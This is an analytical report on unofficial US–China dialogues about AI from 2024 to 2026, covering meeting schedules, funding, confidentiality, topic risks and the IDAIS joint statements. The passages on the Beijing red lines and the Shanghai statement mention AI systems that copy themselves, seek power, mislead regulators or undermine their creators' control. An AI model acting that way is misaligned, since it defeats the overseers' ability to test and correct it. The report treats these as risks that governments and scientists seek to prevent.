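The 2024 rounds show how often the dialogue met when relations were fairly good. In Bali that June, a month after the official AI talks in Geneva, the experts held a session on what the governments should do next. They wanted officials to focus on shared concerns and hold more technical exchanges, CISS reported. In Venice in October, they discussed catastrophic risks, including in armed conflict, and AI-generated disinformation, according to CISS. By then, the two governments had held no official AI talks for almost five months.

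| Round | Date | Place | Days since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | 142 |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | 119 |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | 112 |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | 129 |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | 274 |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | 87 |

Each interval runs from the last day of one round to the first day of the next. The four intervals before the trade war average about 126 days, so the 274-day gap was more than twice the average. The next interval, 87 days, was the project's shortest among rounds with known dates.

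The interval was probably short because of the dialogue's usual schedule more than any sudden improvement in relations. The dialogue often meets in Munich in February, so a round in late autumn was bound to be followed soon by another.

Measuring from one Munich meeting to the next avoids this distortion. From February 2024 to February 2025, the rounds were on average 120 days apart. Over the following year, the average was just over 180 days, close to the 179-day average for the first six rounds. The dialogue therefore had one fewer round than the year before and returned to its original pace of two a year. Xiao and Zhu's claim of two dialogues a year, doubtful for the Taiwan freeze, was true in 2025.

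### Possible causes of the nine-month gap

The organisers have not publicly explained the gap. CISS did not mention the delay when it announced the Dubai round. On the Brookings podcast in the summer of 2026, Hass asked his colleague David Edelman, a member of the American team, what obstacles the dialogue had faced. Edelman named distrust between the two governments and the changing tone of the wider relationship, but did not mention 2025. Xiao and Zhu's remark about halting progress does not explain the gap either, because they were writing about 2019 to 2024.

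The teams may have held smaller meetings between rounds twelve and thirteen. CISS announced two video meetings of the terminology group in 2023, but its notices for these two rounds mention no such meeting between them. Since the project has often worked discreetly, this is weak evidence that there was none.

The timing is consistent with the trade war having delayed a round. At the usual interval, round thirteen would have taken place around the third week of June. The Geneva truce was in force by then, but the organisers would have had to choose a venue and invite several dozen people in April, when tariffs were at their peak and nobody knew when trade talks would start. They may have decided to wait. This was the second time that longer intervals between rounds had coincided with bad relations, after the Taiwan freeze.

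But other dialogues met during the same nine months, and some involved the same Chinese institution, CISS, which held talks with Carnegie in April and October and helped organise the crisis workshop in July. A sensitive subject was not enough to prevent a meeting either, since the group in Jiaxing discussed nuclear strategy in person near the tariff peak. If the trade war delayed the Brookings–Tsinghua round, it did so through something specific to that dialogue, such as the need to bring two large teams to a third country.

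The Dubai round took place sixteen days after Trump and Xi met in Busan. That is very little time to bring together more than thirty people, many of them senior, so the organisers had probably chosen the date before the Busan meeting. If so, they were planning the round during the October escalation or shortly before it. The truce may have removed a reason to cancel the round, but it was probably not why they scheduled it.

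Other changes in 2025 could have caused a delay. A new administration had taken office in Washington, and the American team's leader had served in the previous one. The White House did not publish its AI Action Plan until July, so before then the Americans could say little for certain about their government's policy. Funding may also have contributed. The Minderoo Foundation, an Australian philanthropic organisation, co-hosted the Milan round and supported the Bali round, and its founder spoke in Munich in 2025. CISS did not mention the foundation in its notices for rounds thirteen and fourteen, but it had not done so for the Venice round either, so the omission proves little.

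The gap after round fourteen is another reason for caution. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), published on 18 August 2026, still reported fourteen rounds. By then, at least 187 days had passed without a new round, longer than any interval between rounds from Milan in September 2023 to Munich in February 2025. Yet the trade truce was holding, and in May the two presidents had agreed to start official talks on AI. The dialogue can evidently go six months without a round even when relations are improving. The trade war may explain why the 2025 gap lasted nine months rather than six, but the dates alone cannot establish even that.

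### University workshops in March 2026

The two governments were still not holding official talks on AI in early 2026. Speaking at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Zhao Hai, a scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, called on them to revive the talks, according to Concordia AI. In March, a delegation from the Safe AI Forum (SAIF), which runs IDAIS, visited universities in Beijing and Shanghai. The visit took place ten weeks before the presidents agreed to start a new official dialogue and almost twenty-two months after the only official session, held in Geneva.

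The first workshop was at Peking University on 3 March. The university's Institute for Global Cooperation and Understanding (iGCU) reports in *Exchange Event with the Scholar Delegation from the U.S. Safe AI Forum* (2026) that more than twenty Chinese and American scholars discussed the threats from AI, international agreements, and the prospects for US–China cooperation that year. Scholars from Tsinghua and Columbia universities also took part.

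Three days later the delegation visited I-AIIG at Tsinghua. Xiao Qian of CISS, who is also a vice dean at I-AIIG, attended the meeting, along with experts from the China AI Safety and Development Association and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (I-AIIG, 2026). The association presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, and a Chinese official had confirmed the previous July that the government supported its creation. The academy advises on policy and helps set technical standards. The meeting was unofficial, but some of the Chinese participants worked for organisations with a role in government policy.

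On 10 March, SAIF held a workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai with centres from Fudan and Tongji University. Nearly twenty experts discussed domestic regulation of the most advanced AI, international agreements, and possible joint work. Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at SAIF, compared three ways for the United States and China to check each other's compliance with an AI agreement. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) is Fudan's part of the partnership, and its *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026) calls the three methods oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Governments would need to settle how to verify compliance before they could rely on such an agreement, and the researchers were discussing this while no official AI talks were taking place.

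These workshops were smaller and less formal than the Brookings–Tsinghua rounds. The visitors were mostly policy researchers rather than former officials or generals, and students joined the question session at Fudan. Only the Peking University event was clearly a meeting of Chinese and Americans, since Fudan's organisers described the experts as Chinese and international. Such visits are also easier to arrange than a conference in a third country. SAIF had sent two researchers to I-AIIG on 2 July 2025 (I-AIIG, 2025), halfway through the nine-month gap in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue.

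## What allowed the meetings to continue

Organisers say their dialogues survived partly because of the participants' motives. Edelman said on the Brookings podcast that the Brookings–Tsinghua teams met out of mutual interest, even without trusting each other. Xiao Qian gave three reasons at the Brookings webinar in January 2025. Both teams thought the subject extremely important, and both believed that the two countries could not risk a misunderstanding about it, even if their governments weren't ready to discuss it. They also had a precedent in the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions.

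Whether the meetings continue depends partly on how organisers pay for and run them, and on the consent of two governments that could prevent them. The scholars' wish to keep talking also matters, but scholars in other fields presumably shared it, and some of their dialogues stopped.

### Private money

Kahl told the webinar that the dialogue would not be possible without the Minderoo Foundation. In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026), Yaqi Li names a second funder, the Berggruen Institute, a private think tank in Los Angeles, and stresses that neither government provides the money. A change of administration or a crisis over Taiwan therefore doesn't automatically cut the budget. Foundations also fund other exchanges. The Henry Luce Foundation, for example, supported conferences in Beijing and Washington in late 2023, according to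 CSIS's *U.S.-China Scholarly Exchange*.

This independence has limits. CISS belongs to a public university, so the Chinese state indirectly supports the Chinese half of the project. Private donors also have views of their own. Andrew Forrest, Minderoo's founder, used his welcoming remarks at the webinar to promote the slogan "no harm to citizens" as a principle for military AI. (Kahl said that Brookings was committed to its independence.)

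Guest and colleagues advise organisers to avoid funders seen as tied to a political party or to a hawkish or dovish line on the other country. They cite the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons. Pugwash seems to have lost credibility in the United States because much of its money came from Cyrus Eaton, whom critics considered biased towards communism.

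### Third countries and private rooms

The first Brookings–Tsinghua round was in Beijing, but every later in-person round with a known venue took place in a third country. Guest and colleagues recommend neutral ground because it gives neither side symbolic control, which may make people more willing to attend and speak freely. Meeting in a third country also means that neither team needs a visa from the other's government.

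Meserole told the webinar that the teams agreed at the start to avoid publicity and published nothing about the dialogue for the first few years. Secrecy also helps governments, which Edelman said keep "total deniability" over what a Track II meeting produces. A government that has broken off official contact can presumably let scholars keep meeting without seeming to back down.

Other series are less secretive. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations holds its digital economy dialogue off the record but publishes the delegates' names and a text they have agreed on. But Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR, in the KPBS report, that people in the AI dialogues she attended in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026 spoke more candidly because they didn't need to reach a public consensus.

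Familiarity between the teams also helped. Meserole credited dinners and side conversations with building trust, and said it was an advantage that the teams knew each other before the pandemic forced them online. Kahl described the teams as consistent, although people have joined and left. Xiao Qian said the Chinese side draws on a pool of nearly thirty experts, not all of whom attend each time. The dialogue can therefore probably go ahead even if several cannot travel.

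The organisers also chose tasks that kept the discussions away from the wider dispute. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos on how AI systems can fail. Meserole thought the memos weakened the argument that military AI should be rushed into service because the other side didn't understand the dangers and would cut corners anyway. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of the crisis scenarios, wrote them so that either country could have caused the accident. At in-person meetings, she put Americans and Chinese on the same team.

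Dong Ting of CISS said that defining terms gave the experts something to work on when substantive US–China dialogue was becoming harder. That is a sensible way to keep a group together, but regular meetings can then obscure a shift to safer subjects. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams did not shift completely, since they were still working through military scenarios in Milan in 2023.

### Keeping sensitive knowledge out of the room

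A government that tolerates private meetings might still stop them if it thought participants were giving away secrets. *Topics for track IIs* (Guest and Williams, 2024), published in May 2024 by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes two dangers. "Proliferation" is the spread of information about how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use capabilities. "Unintended capabilities disclosure" is the spread of information, against a government's wishes, about how capable its country's systems already are.

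Proliferation is hard to avoid when sharing safety knowledge, because that knowledge often has other uses. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's judgements to steer a system's behaviour, makes the system both safer and more useful. Teaching this method to a rival could therefore improve the rival's weapons.

Participants can disclose information by accident. If one mentions that a company has begun testing its models for a dangerous skill, others may infer that the models are close to acquiring it. Rivals could use this information to prepare countermeasures or attack a known weakness. Companies similarly worry that employees might reveal what the company has achieved internally.

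Guest and Williams apply roughly the same test to every topic. A topic is lower-risk if people can discuss it without non-public information about technical details or anyone's capabilities.

| Theme | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies' safety practices | Lessons from outside audits and from hiring people to attack a model before release | Audit details that expose a model's design or training data |
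| National regulation | Whether one regulator or several should oversee AI | Dangerous abilities seen in unreleased systems |
| International rules | "Red lines" that no developer should cross; new institutions | Evidence from experiments on unreleased systems |
| Keeping AI from reckless or malicious actors in third countries | When researchers should withhold results | How companies protect their models from theft |
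| How accidents or misuse could happen | Published research | Problems a company has seen in its own private systems |
| Technical safety methods | Detecting abnormal behaviour; stopping systems from seeking power; safety when several systems interact | Better ways to train systems with human feedback |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | Whether a system can evade human control | Whether a system can help build biological weapons |

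The last row depends on how such tests work. To see whether a system has a dangerous ability, testers often try to bring it out through careful prompting or extra training. Explaining how to test for skill with biological weapons may therefore also explain how to obtain that skill. A rival would find it harder to turn a system's ability to escape its developers into a weapon, although Guest and Williams concede that some tests for this ability could help people build more capable autonomous systems.

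Guest and colleagues warned in 2023 against exaggerating the danger of leaks. They argued that researchers who want to share a technical insight can already publish it or present it at a conference, and those who think sharing it is wrong will probably keep quiet at a dialogue too. The argument is persuasive about proliferation but less so about disclosure, because people can unintentionally reveal how advanced a project is. Guest and Williams also leave out espionage against attendees, which no choice of topic can prevent.

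The rules also have a drawback. Guest and Williams acknowledge that several of these discussions might be more productive if participants could cite unpublished evidence. Without it, the safest conversations could cover only material that both sides have already read.

Other specialists divide topics between official and unofficial talks differently. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* assigns to government talks both tests for dangerous capabilities and efforts to keep AI from non-state actors, and recommends new approaches to safety for unofficial Track II talks. Guest and Williams would let unofficial dialogues take on part of the work on testing and on limiting the spread of AI. Subjects reserved for governments have no forum when official talks lapse.

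### Advice on participants, agenda and publicity

Guest and colleagues based their wider advice on Pugwash, a 1975 conference on genetic engineering at Asilomar in California, a series of workshops on AI ethics, and handbooks for mediators in violent conflicts. They said they had little experience of AI safety dialogues. Their recommendations are reasoned analogies, and nobody has tested them against both successful and failed dialogues.

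Participants should have good connections to the institutions they hope to influence and be ready to look beyond official positions. A delegation should include people with different views of the other country, since hawks at home may dismiss a meeting of doves. Adding people from third countries can make the meeting feel less like a contest, but most of the other leading AI countries are American allies, so their presence may make the dialogue seem skewed against China. Participants should also know how little influence some of their counterparts have. Otherwise, trust suffers when a counterpart's employer does the opposite of what that person advocated.

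They favour technical questions for the agenda, because these more often have a right answer that people can work towards together. If the full group gets stuck, a smaller one may find it easier to agree. They suggest spending little time on military uses of AI, because people tend to see national security as a contest that one side must lose. They also advise facilitators to keep the discussion on safety, since descriptions of how powerful AI could become sometimes make listeners more eager to build it.

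The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue goes against two of these suggestions because it is bilateral and largely about military AI. Guest and colleagues made their suggestions mainly for meetings where technical experts discuss AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Still, the dialogue has lasted seven years, which suggests that such talks can continue with a military agenda.

Guest and colleagues recommend the Chatham House rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. People can then speak freely, and a good proposal doesn't become controversial because of who made it. Organisers might name only some attendees, because publicity gives some people credibility and exposes others to attack at home. Guest and colleagues would not try to hide the names from governments.

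One suggestion is to publish a summary after each meeting. If each country can see that experts in the other are worried about AI, it has less reason to assume that the other will ignore safety. Secrecy can also undermine a meeting's legitimacy. Paul Berg, the main organiser of the Asilomar conference, thought that inviting journalists had kept its recommendations from looking like the work of a secretive group of scientists.

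### What governments still control

The Chinese and American organisers keep their governments informed through official observers and summary reports, which Xiao and Zhu describe as a way of maintaining communication with both governments. This probably also makes the governments more willing to tolerate the meetings, since officials who know what the experts are discussing have less reason to fear it. But official observers need a superior's permission to attend, and a government can withdraw it.

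The Chinese team depends on the state more directly. Most of the seventeen people on CISS's 2024 list work at universities, but the two retired colonels came from the military's National Defense University, and another member is a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. Guest and colleagues expect Chinese participants in general to have closer government ties than Americans, as Soviet scientists did at Pugwash. They don't think these ties are a reason to exclude Chinese participants, but the ties may limit what participants can say and affect how others interpret it. Li says Western researchers have to ask whether a Chinese co-author is offering independent analysis or a state message.

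Americans need less permission to take part, but doing so can be risky for them too. Guest and colleagues warn that critics may accuse participants of helping an adversary or of conducting foreign policy without authority. China-US Focus cites a study in which US scientists with Chinese collaborators became less productive after the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, began investigations.

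Both governments can easily stop a meeting by restricting travel. According to the Hoover Institution, Chinese institutions before 2020 needed central government approval to host foreigners, and officials vetted the topics and guests. Chinese scholars could generally make only one foreign trip a year, and some had to hand over their passports. A strict one-trip rule would have prevented any of them from attending all three Brookings–Tsinghua rounds of 2024, so either the authorities relaxed the rule or made exceptions, or CISS sent different people each time.

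Visas are the other obstacle. According to Good Authority, in 2019, the year the dialogue began, US officials denied or restricted visas for about thirty Chinese experts on international relations, and Beijing restricted some American scholars. Some of the Chinese experts were among the most constructive voices on relations with the United States. NPR's *Visas Are The Newest Weapon In U.S.-China Rivalry* reports that the US embassy cancelled one think-tank director's ten-year visa without explanation. He refused to apply for a single-entry visa, which required him to list fifteen years of travel. Zhu Feng, a prominent scholar, could not enter the country at all. American authorities had asked him about involvement with the Chinese military, according to the South China Morning Post's *No China-US cold war but visa freeze puts mutual insight on ice*. A team that included retired colonels could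 expect the same question.

These problems continued in 2024, when US officials accused Beijing of impeding academic exchanges and China's foreign ministry complained that American border officers were harassing and deporting Chinese students, according to The Star's *Beijing has impeded efforts to increase academic exchanges* (2024). USCET (2026), an American educational exchange organisation, reported that China was still denying visas to some American scholars because of their work. A few well-known exit bans, which stop foreigners from leaving China, had also made others nervous about going.

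None of the main meetings during the trade war is known to have taken place in the United States. Visas may be one reason. Meeting in Dubai or Munich avoids that problem for both sides, but Chinese participants from state institutions still need permission to leave China.

Governments can also encourage these contacts. In July 2023, while the military channels were shut, American academics held three days of talks at Peking University and visited both the Chinese Foreign Ministry and the US Embassy, according to Stanford FSI's *Scott Rozelle Joins Track Two Diplomacy Efforts on Scholarly Exchange*. Stanford SCCEI, a research centre on China's economy, says such delegations typically have "the blessing of the governments". Those talks concerned scholarly exchange, a less sensitive subject than military AI. But Chinese government agencies also joined a Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing in August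 2026 that had AI on its agenda, according to MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026).

The US government may have become less interested in these dialogues. Some participants told NPR in September 2026 that the Trump administration was less engaged with Track II than its predecessors, and that this made the work harder. The report, published by KPBS, does not name them or mention any meeting that failed as a result. Xiao Qian had already said in January 2025, before Trump returned to office, that more sanctions made dialogue more difficult.

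### Dialogues that shrank or stopped

The Hoover Institution reported that several long-standing Track II series had shrunk or stopped before 2020, which scholars blamed on new Chinese rules and uncertainty about how officials would apply them. The meetings that continued had become less candid. Cato Institute's *We All Lose US-China Visa Wars* describes a missed chance to discuss unofficially how to avoid military confrontation. The writer later learned that the Chinese side had always needed an extra level of approval for foreign participants, but people had routinely ignored this requirement until officials began to enforce it.

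Neither account mentions a dialogue on AI. No organiser appears to have announced that either government closed an AI dialogue, but organisers have little reason to publicise closures or cancelled meetings.

That silence makes the organisers' explanations harder to judge, because these organisers ran dialogues that survived. The groups that stopped may also have had private funding, old friendships and strict confidentiality. Without knowing how those groups worked, it is impossible to tell which of these arrangements kept the other dialogues going.

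### Did AI exchange outlast climate and arms control?

Li argues that research cooperation on AI intensified as policy cooperation broke down, and that it survived a political freeze that climate and arms-control channels could not. Unlike AI research exchange, climate cooperation relied on sponsorship by presidents and envoys, and it shrank when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. Li adds that both countries face the same technical risks, that no established international body assesses those risks, and that researchers who have worked together stay in touch when an official channel closes.

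The essay, a runner-up for a student-style prize in China Focus's annual contest, is an argument rather than a study. It cites the Safe AI Forum's March 2026 workshop as evidence that cooperation survived, and Li has held a research role at the Fudan centre that co-hosted the workshop.

The comparison with climate sets official climate talks against unofficial AI talks. Comparing official talks on both subjects gives the opposite result, since the climate talks resumed within fifteen months of their suspension, while the AI talks lapsed for more than two years. Unofficial exchanges on arms control also survived, including the Jiaxing meeting on nuclear strategy. The unofficial channel lasted in each case, and AI does not seem to have been unusual in this respect.

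Li's other reasons vary in strength. Climate change is also a shared risk, so shared risk alone cannot explain why AI dialogue would do better. The lack of an international scientific body makes unofficial research more valuable but doesn't protect it. Li's point about personal networks is better supported, because members of the CISS team met Carnegie's experts during the nine-month gap in their dialogue with Brookings. However, of the five people whose careers Li traces as examples, only Brian Tse of Concordia AI went on to work in Beijing, so the network may depend on very few people on the Chinese side.

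Li is right that private money removes the need for a political sponsor, but the dialogues still need permission. A sponsor has to keep acting for cooperation to continue, while officials can tolerate a meeting by doing nothing. Unofficial dialogue is therefore fairly resistant to neglect, such as the long lapse in official AI talks, but much less resistant to a government that wants it to stop. The Chinese military experts at the Milan round in 2023 could hardly have attended if Beijing had objected.

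## What the joint statements and glossary contain

Participants in three of the dialogues have published agreed texts. IDAIS has issued five statements asking governments and AI companies to act. The Brookings–Tsinghua teams have worked on a glossary of AI terms, and the National Committee's digital economy dialogue has made recommendations to both governments. These texts are the best public evidence of what the talks produced while officials were not discussing AI. The requests became more practical between 2023 and 2026, but the participants left governments to make most of the hard decisions, such as how dangerous a system must be before a rule applies to it.

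### Who signed the IDAIS statements

The joint statements show what their signatories accepted, but they give little idea of how common those views are in either country, because organisers choose whom to invite and people who strongly disagree can stay away or decline to sign. Toby Ord, an Oxford researcher who attended the Beijing meeting, found "remarkable agreement" there on AI safety and red lines, according to Silicon UK, but the participants had all accepted an invitation to discuss extreme risks.

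IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the signatories of the first four statements, so readers can count them.

| Statement | Signatories | Based in China | Developers of large AI models with staff who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 19 | 4 | None |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 24 | 13 | Zhipu AI, ByteDance |
| Venice, September 2024 | 32 | 12 | Zhipu AI, Anthropic |
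| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 15 | Stepfun, Anthropic |

The Chinese share grew quickly after Oxford, but many of the other signatories were not American. Hinton and Bengio work in Canada, and others came from Britain, Singapore and elsewhere. Only a few of the Beijing signatories worked at American institutions, including Stuart Russell and Dawn Song of the University of California, Berkeley. The head of Zhipu AI signed in Beijing, but nobody from a leading American AI company did. Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in Venice and Shanghai. No employee of OpenAI or Google signed any of the four statements.

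Many people signed more than one of the five statements, so the statements do not show that five independent groups of experts reached the same view. Russell, Bengio, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu who now works at Tsinghua, started the series and signed all five. Few signatories held government posts. One who did was Ong Chen Hui, from the Singapore agency that regulates digital media, who signed in Venice.

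### Oxford: registration and shutdown

The Oxford statement came out on 31 October 2023. That is probably not the date of the meeting, which had taken place "earlier this month" according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). (CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI, Russell's research group at Berkeley and a partner in the event.)

The scientists wanted governments to require registration of AI models above a certain capability level, including copies and modified versions of open-source models. They also asked governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require outside audits of companies' security and safety. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments and predict how their systems would behave in outside tests and after release. Regulators could then compare the predictions with what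 happened.

The scientists also called for "clear red lines". If an AI system crossed one, its developer would have to shut it down at once, along with every copy. They did not list any red lines, set a capability threshold, or name a body to coordinate governments. They gave a firm number only for funding, asking leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, and governments to fund academic and non-profit safety research in at least the same proportion.

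Shutting down every copy of an open-weight model would be very hard because anyone can download its files. In 2026, the London statement called open-weight releases irreversible and asked governments and developers to delay the most dangerous ones.

### Beijing: five red lines

The second meeting took place on 10–11 March 2024, with the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, as co-host. The scientists filled in the list that the Oxford statement had left blank. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five things that no AI system should do:

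- Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. This includes building a new system that is as capable as itself or more so.
- Act to "unduly increase its power and influence".
- Substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or break the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons.
- Carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm.
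- Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross one of the other lines.

The other four rules depend on the rule on deception. For example, a regulator can check whether a system is able to help design a weapon only if the system doesn't hide that ability during tests.

The list is specific about types of behaviour but vague about degree. A regulator could not apply "unduly", "substantially" or "serious" without definitions. For example, it is unclear whether a cyberattack that costs a company a million dollars would cross the line. The scientists knew this and called for ways to turn the red lines into usable tests before AI systems came close to crossing them.

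The red lines also leave out most military uses of AI. The rule on cyberattacks covers a system acting autonomously, not an army using AI to carry out an attack that a commander has ordered. Drone swarms and AI advice to commanders are not on the list either. These omissions probably made it easier for Chinese and Western scientists to agree, because neither side had to criticise its own armed forces. Governments would still need to agree on military uses, and the Brookings–Tsinghua teams have spent much of their time on them.

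The enforcement plan was more ambitious. Governments would immediately start registering AI models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Countries would adopt matching rules, and an international audit would check them, though the scientists did not say who would carry it out. A country whose rules fell short would lose access to global markets for its AI. Developers would have to show that their systems would not cross the red lines, through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Washington and Beijing would both have had to let outsiders judge their domestic law when they had not yet held their first official talks on AI.

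On the second day, the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and to chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI. The officials "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). The organisers did not name the officials or mention any commitment from them.

### Venice: institutions and verification

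The third meeting, on 5–8 September 2024, was more about how governments could enforce such limits. The Berggruen Institute, which also funds the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, hosted it at its building in Venice. After the scientists discussed their proposals, policymakers and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, joined them. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) contains three main proposals.

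Their first proposal was that governments prepare for emergencies together. Each country would have an authority able to detect and respond to AI incidents, and an international body would bring these authorities together. The authorities would agree on a minimum set of measures, including model registration and "tripwires" (warning signs that require a response), and write a shared contingency plan for severe incidents.

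Their second proposal was a "safety assurance framework". Before releasing a model above a set level of capability, a developer would have to submit a safety case, an argument backed by evidence that the system is safe. Engineers in other high-risk industries already do this. Regulators would set early-warning thresholds somewhat below the red lines, and a model that crossed one of these thresholds would face much stricter checks. Governments could then require independent experts to approve its safety case before the developer continued training. Monitoring would continue after release, because AI systems may behave unexpectedly when they interact with each other.

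The third proposal was for research on verification methods that would let governments check safety claims by AI developers and, eventually, other governments. These methods might include independent audits, software that keeps records, and mechanisms built into AI chips. This proposal dealt most directly with mistrust between the United States and China, because a government that can check compliance doesn't have to rely on the other side's word. The methods were not yet ready for governments to use, so the scientists asked for research funding.

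The signatories weakened at least one request before the final version. Soon after the meeting, Nathan Gardels, a co-founder of the Berggruen Institute, published what appears to be an earlier text in *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In that text, the new research funds would grow to a third of spending on AI research and development, in line with the Oxford and Beijing statements. In the final text, they would grow to "a significant fraction". The earlier text also asked developers to show a "low probability of harm", while the final one sets an arguably stricter standard of proof by requiring a quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community.

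The Oxford statement had already described AI safety as a global public good and proposed registration and audits. The Venice statement's advance over it was the detail about which institutions would carry out its proposals. Gardels, however, called the three Venice proposals the first consensus between leading scientists from East and West on regulating AI as a global public good.

### Shanghai: deception as a present problem

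In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists turned to AI systems that deceive people or resist control. They emphasised that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Concordia AI noted that earlier IDAIS statements had described such risks as mostly in the future. The new statement included examples and case studies.

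According to FAR.AI's account of the series, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, the signatories made three requests. Developers should have to evaluate advanced systems thoroughly, let testers attack them, and monitor them before and after release. The international community should agree on red lines that others can verify and have an international body coordinate standards. Researchers should look for ways to design systems that are safe from the beginning, instead of adding protections later.

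Most of these policy requests repeated the Beijing and Venice statements, though the evidence was newer. The repetition is understandable, since governments had not acted on the earlier requests. The scientists again met senior Chinese officials and technology executives after their discussions. FAR.AI describes meetings with such officials after both the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, but no equivalent meeting with American officials.

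### London: a common threat from non-state actors

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026, a month before Trump's visit to Beijing. The scientists focused on criminals, terrorists and individuals who might use AI to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. The statement, published by Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), recommends that states recognise a common threat and commit to preventing it. It gives "the US and China in particular" a special responsibility for coordination.

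This is an easier basis for cooperation than the earlier statements, because a government doesn't have to give up any of its own weapons to agree that neither country wants a terrorist to shut down hospitals. The signatories also warned that they expected people with very limited means to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, so it should be possible to judge by April 2027 whether they were right.

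On cyberattacks, they asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, if necessary, a delay. They wanted a "legal compact" to set these thresholds, so that the system would not depend only on companies' promises. Trusted defenders would get access to a powerful model before attackers could use the model, so they could fix the weaknesses it found. Countries would also share warning signs of AI-enabled attacks.

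On biological risk, the signatories wanted companies that make DNA to order to be required to screen orders for dangerous sequences, and governments to coordinate the rules. They said developers of open-weight models should study how to remove the most dangerous biological knowledge from training data, because they cannot withdraw a model after release. The signatories admitted that this would only slow the spread of such knowledge. They also proposed a tiered system of oversight, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, in which the authorities would get early access to test the most worrying systems.

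The London statement is the most specific of the five about what each group should do, although it contains no threshold. It is less ambitious about international institutions than the Beijing and Venice statements, in which the scientists wanted global standards backed by restrictions on market access. In London, they asked leading countries to develop their own capacity to evaluate AI systems and to share information. The Chinese and American governments could begin most of this work separately, even without an official dialogue.

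### Differences between the English and Chinese texts

IDAIS publishes its statements in English and Chinese, but the two versions do not always match. In the English Oxford statement, developers "should" demonstrate to regulators' satisfaction that their systems will not cross red lines. In the Chinese version, they "must" prove this and obtain the regulators' approval, which is closer to licensing. The English text calls AI safety a "global public good", an economic term for something that benefits everyone and that nobody can be excluded from, while the Chinese text calls it a common interest of the whole world. The Venice statement, though, uses the standard Chinese term for a public good.

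The London texts give different figures for what is at stake. The English has "trillions of dollars and millions of lives", while the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. The difference is presumably a translation error, and it doesn't affect any of the requests.

The definitions of "non-state actors" differ in a more important way. In English, the term includes individuals, criminal groups and other non-governmental entities with the intent and capacity to misuse AI. In Chinese, it means groups or individuals acting without a government's authorisation. A private hacking company working secretly for a government might count under the English definition, because it is not part of the government, but not under the Chinese one, because it has the government's authorisation. This ambiguity may do little harm in a statement by scientists,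 but in an agreement between governments it could lead each side to believe that the other had broken its word.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua glossary

The Brookings–Tsinghua teams began their glossary to prevent misunderstandings of this kind. According to CISS's *China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Interim Report* (2024), they drew on official and authoritative documents from both countries. They aimed to find common ground "while acknowledging differences", so an entry did not need a single agreed definition. The Chinese team proposed 64 terms and the American team 42.

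The 25 terms that CISS counted as jointly interpreted may just be the 25 that appeared on both teams' lists in September 2023. If so, the two lists contained 81 different terms, and each included many that the other lacked. The teams were still discussing the first six terms in February 2024, so they had probably not agreed on the meaning of all 25 by then.

The first six terms in the glossary were weapons systems, unmanned systems, autonomy and automation, autonomous weapons systems, lethality, and human-machine interaction. These terms are hard to separate. A drone flown by remote control is unmanned but not autonomous. A machine that follows a fixed sequence of steps is automated, but people disagree about how much choice a machine must have to count as autonomous.

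The difference matters for any ban. Suppose one country calls a weapon autonomous if it can choose and attack targets without further human input, and another uses the word only if nobody can stop the weapon after launch. Both could promise not to use autonomous weapons. The second country could then deploy a drone that picks its own targets but has an abort button, and sincerely claim to have kept its promise, while the first would see a violation. If a glossary recorded both meanings, negotiators would know about the disagreement before they signed anything, although the glossary would not settle it.

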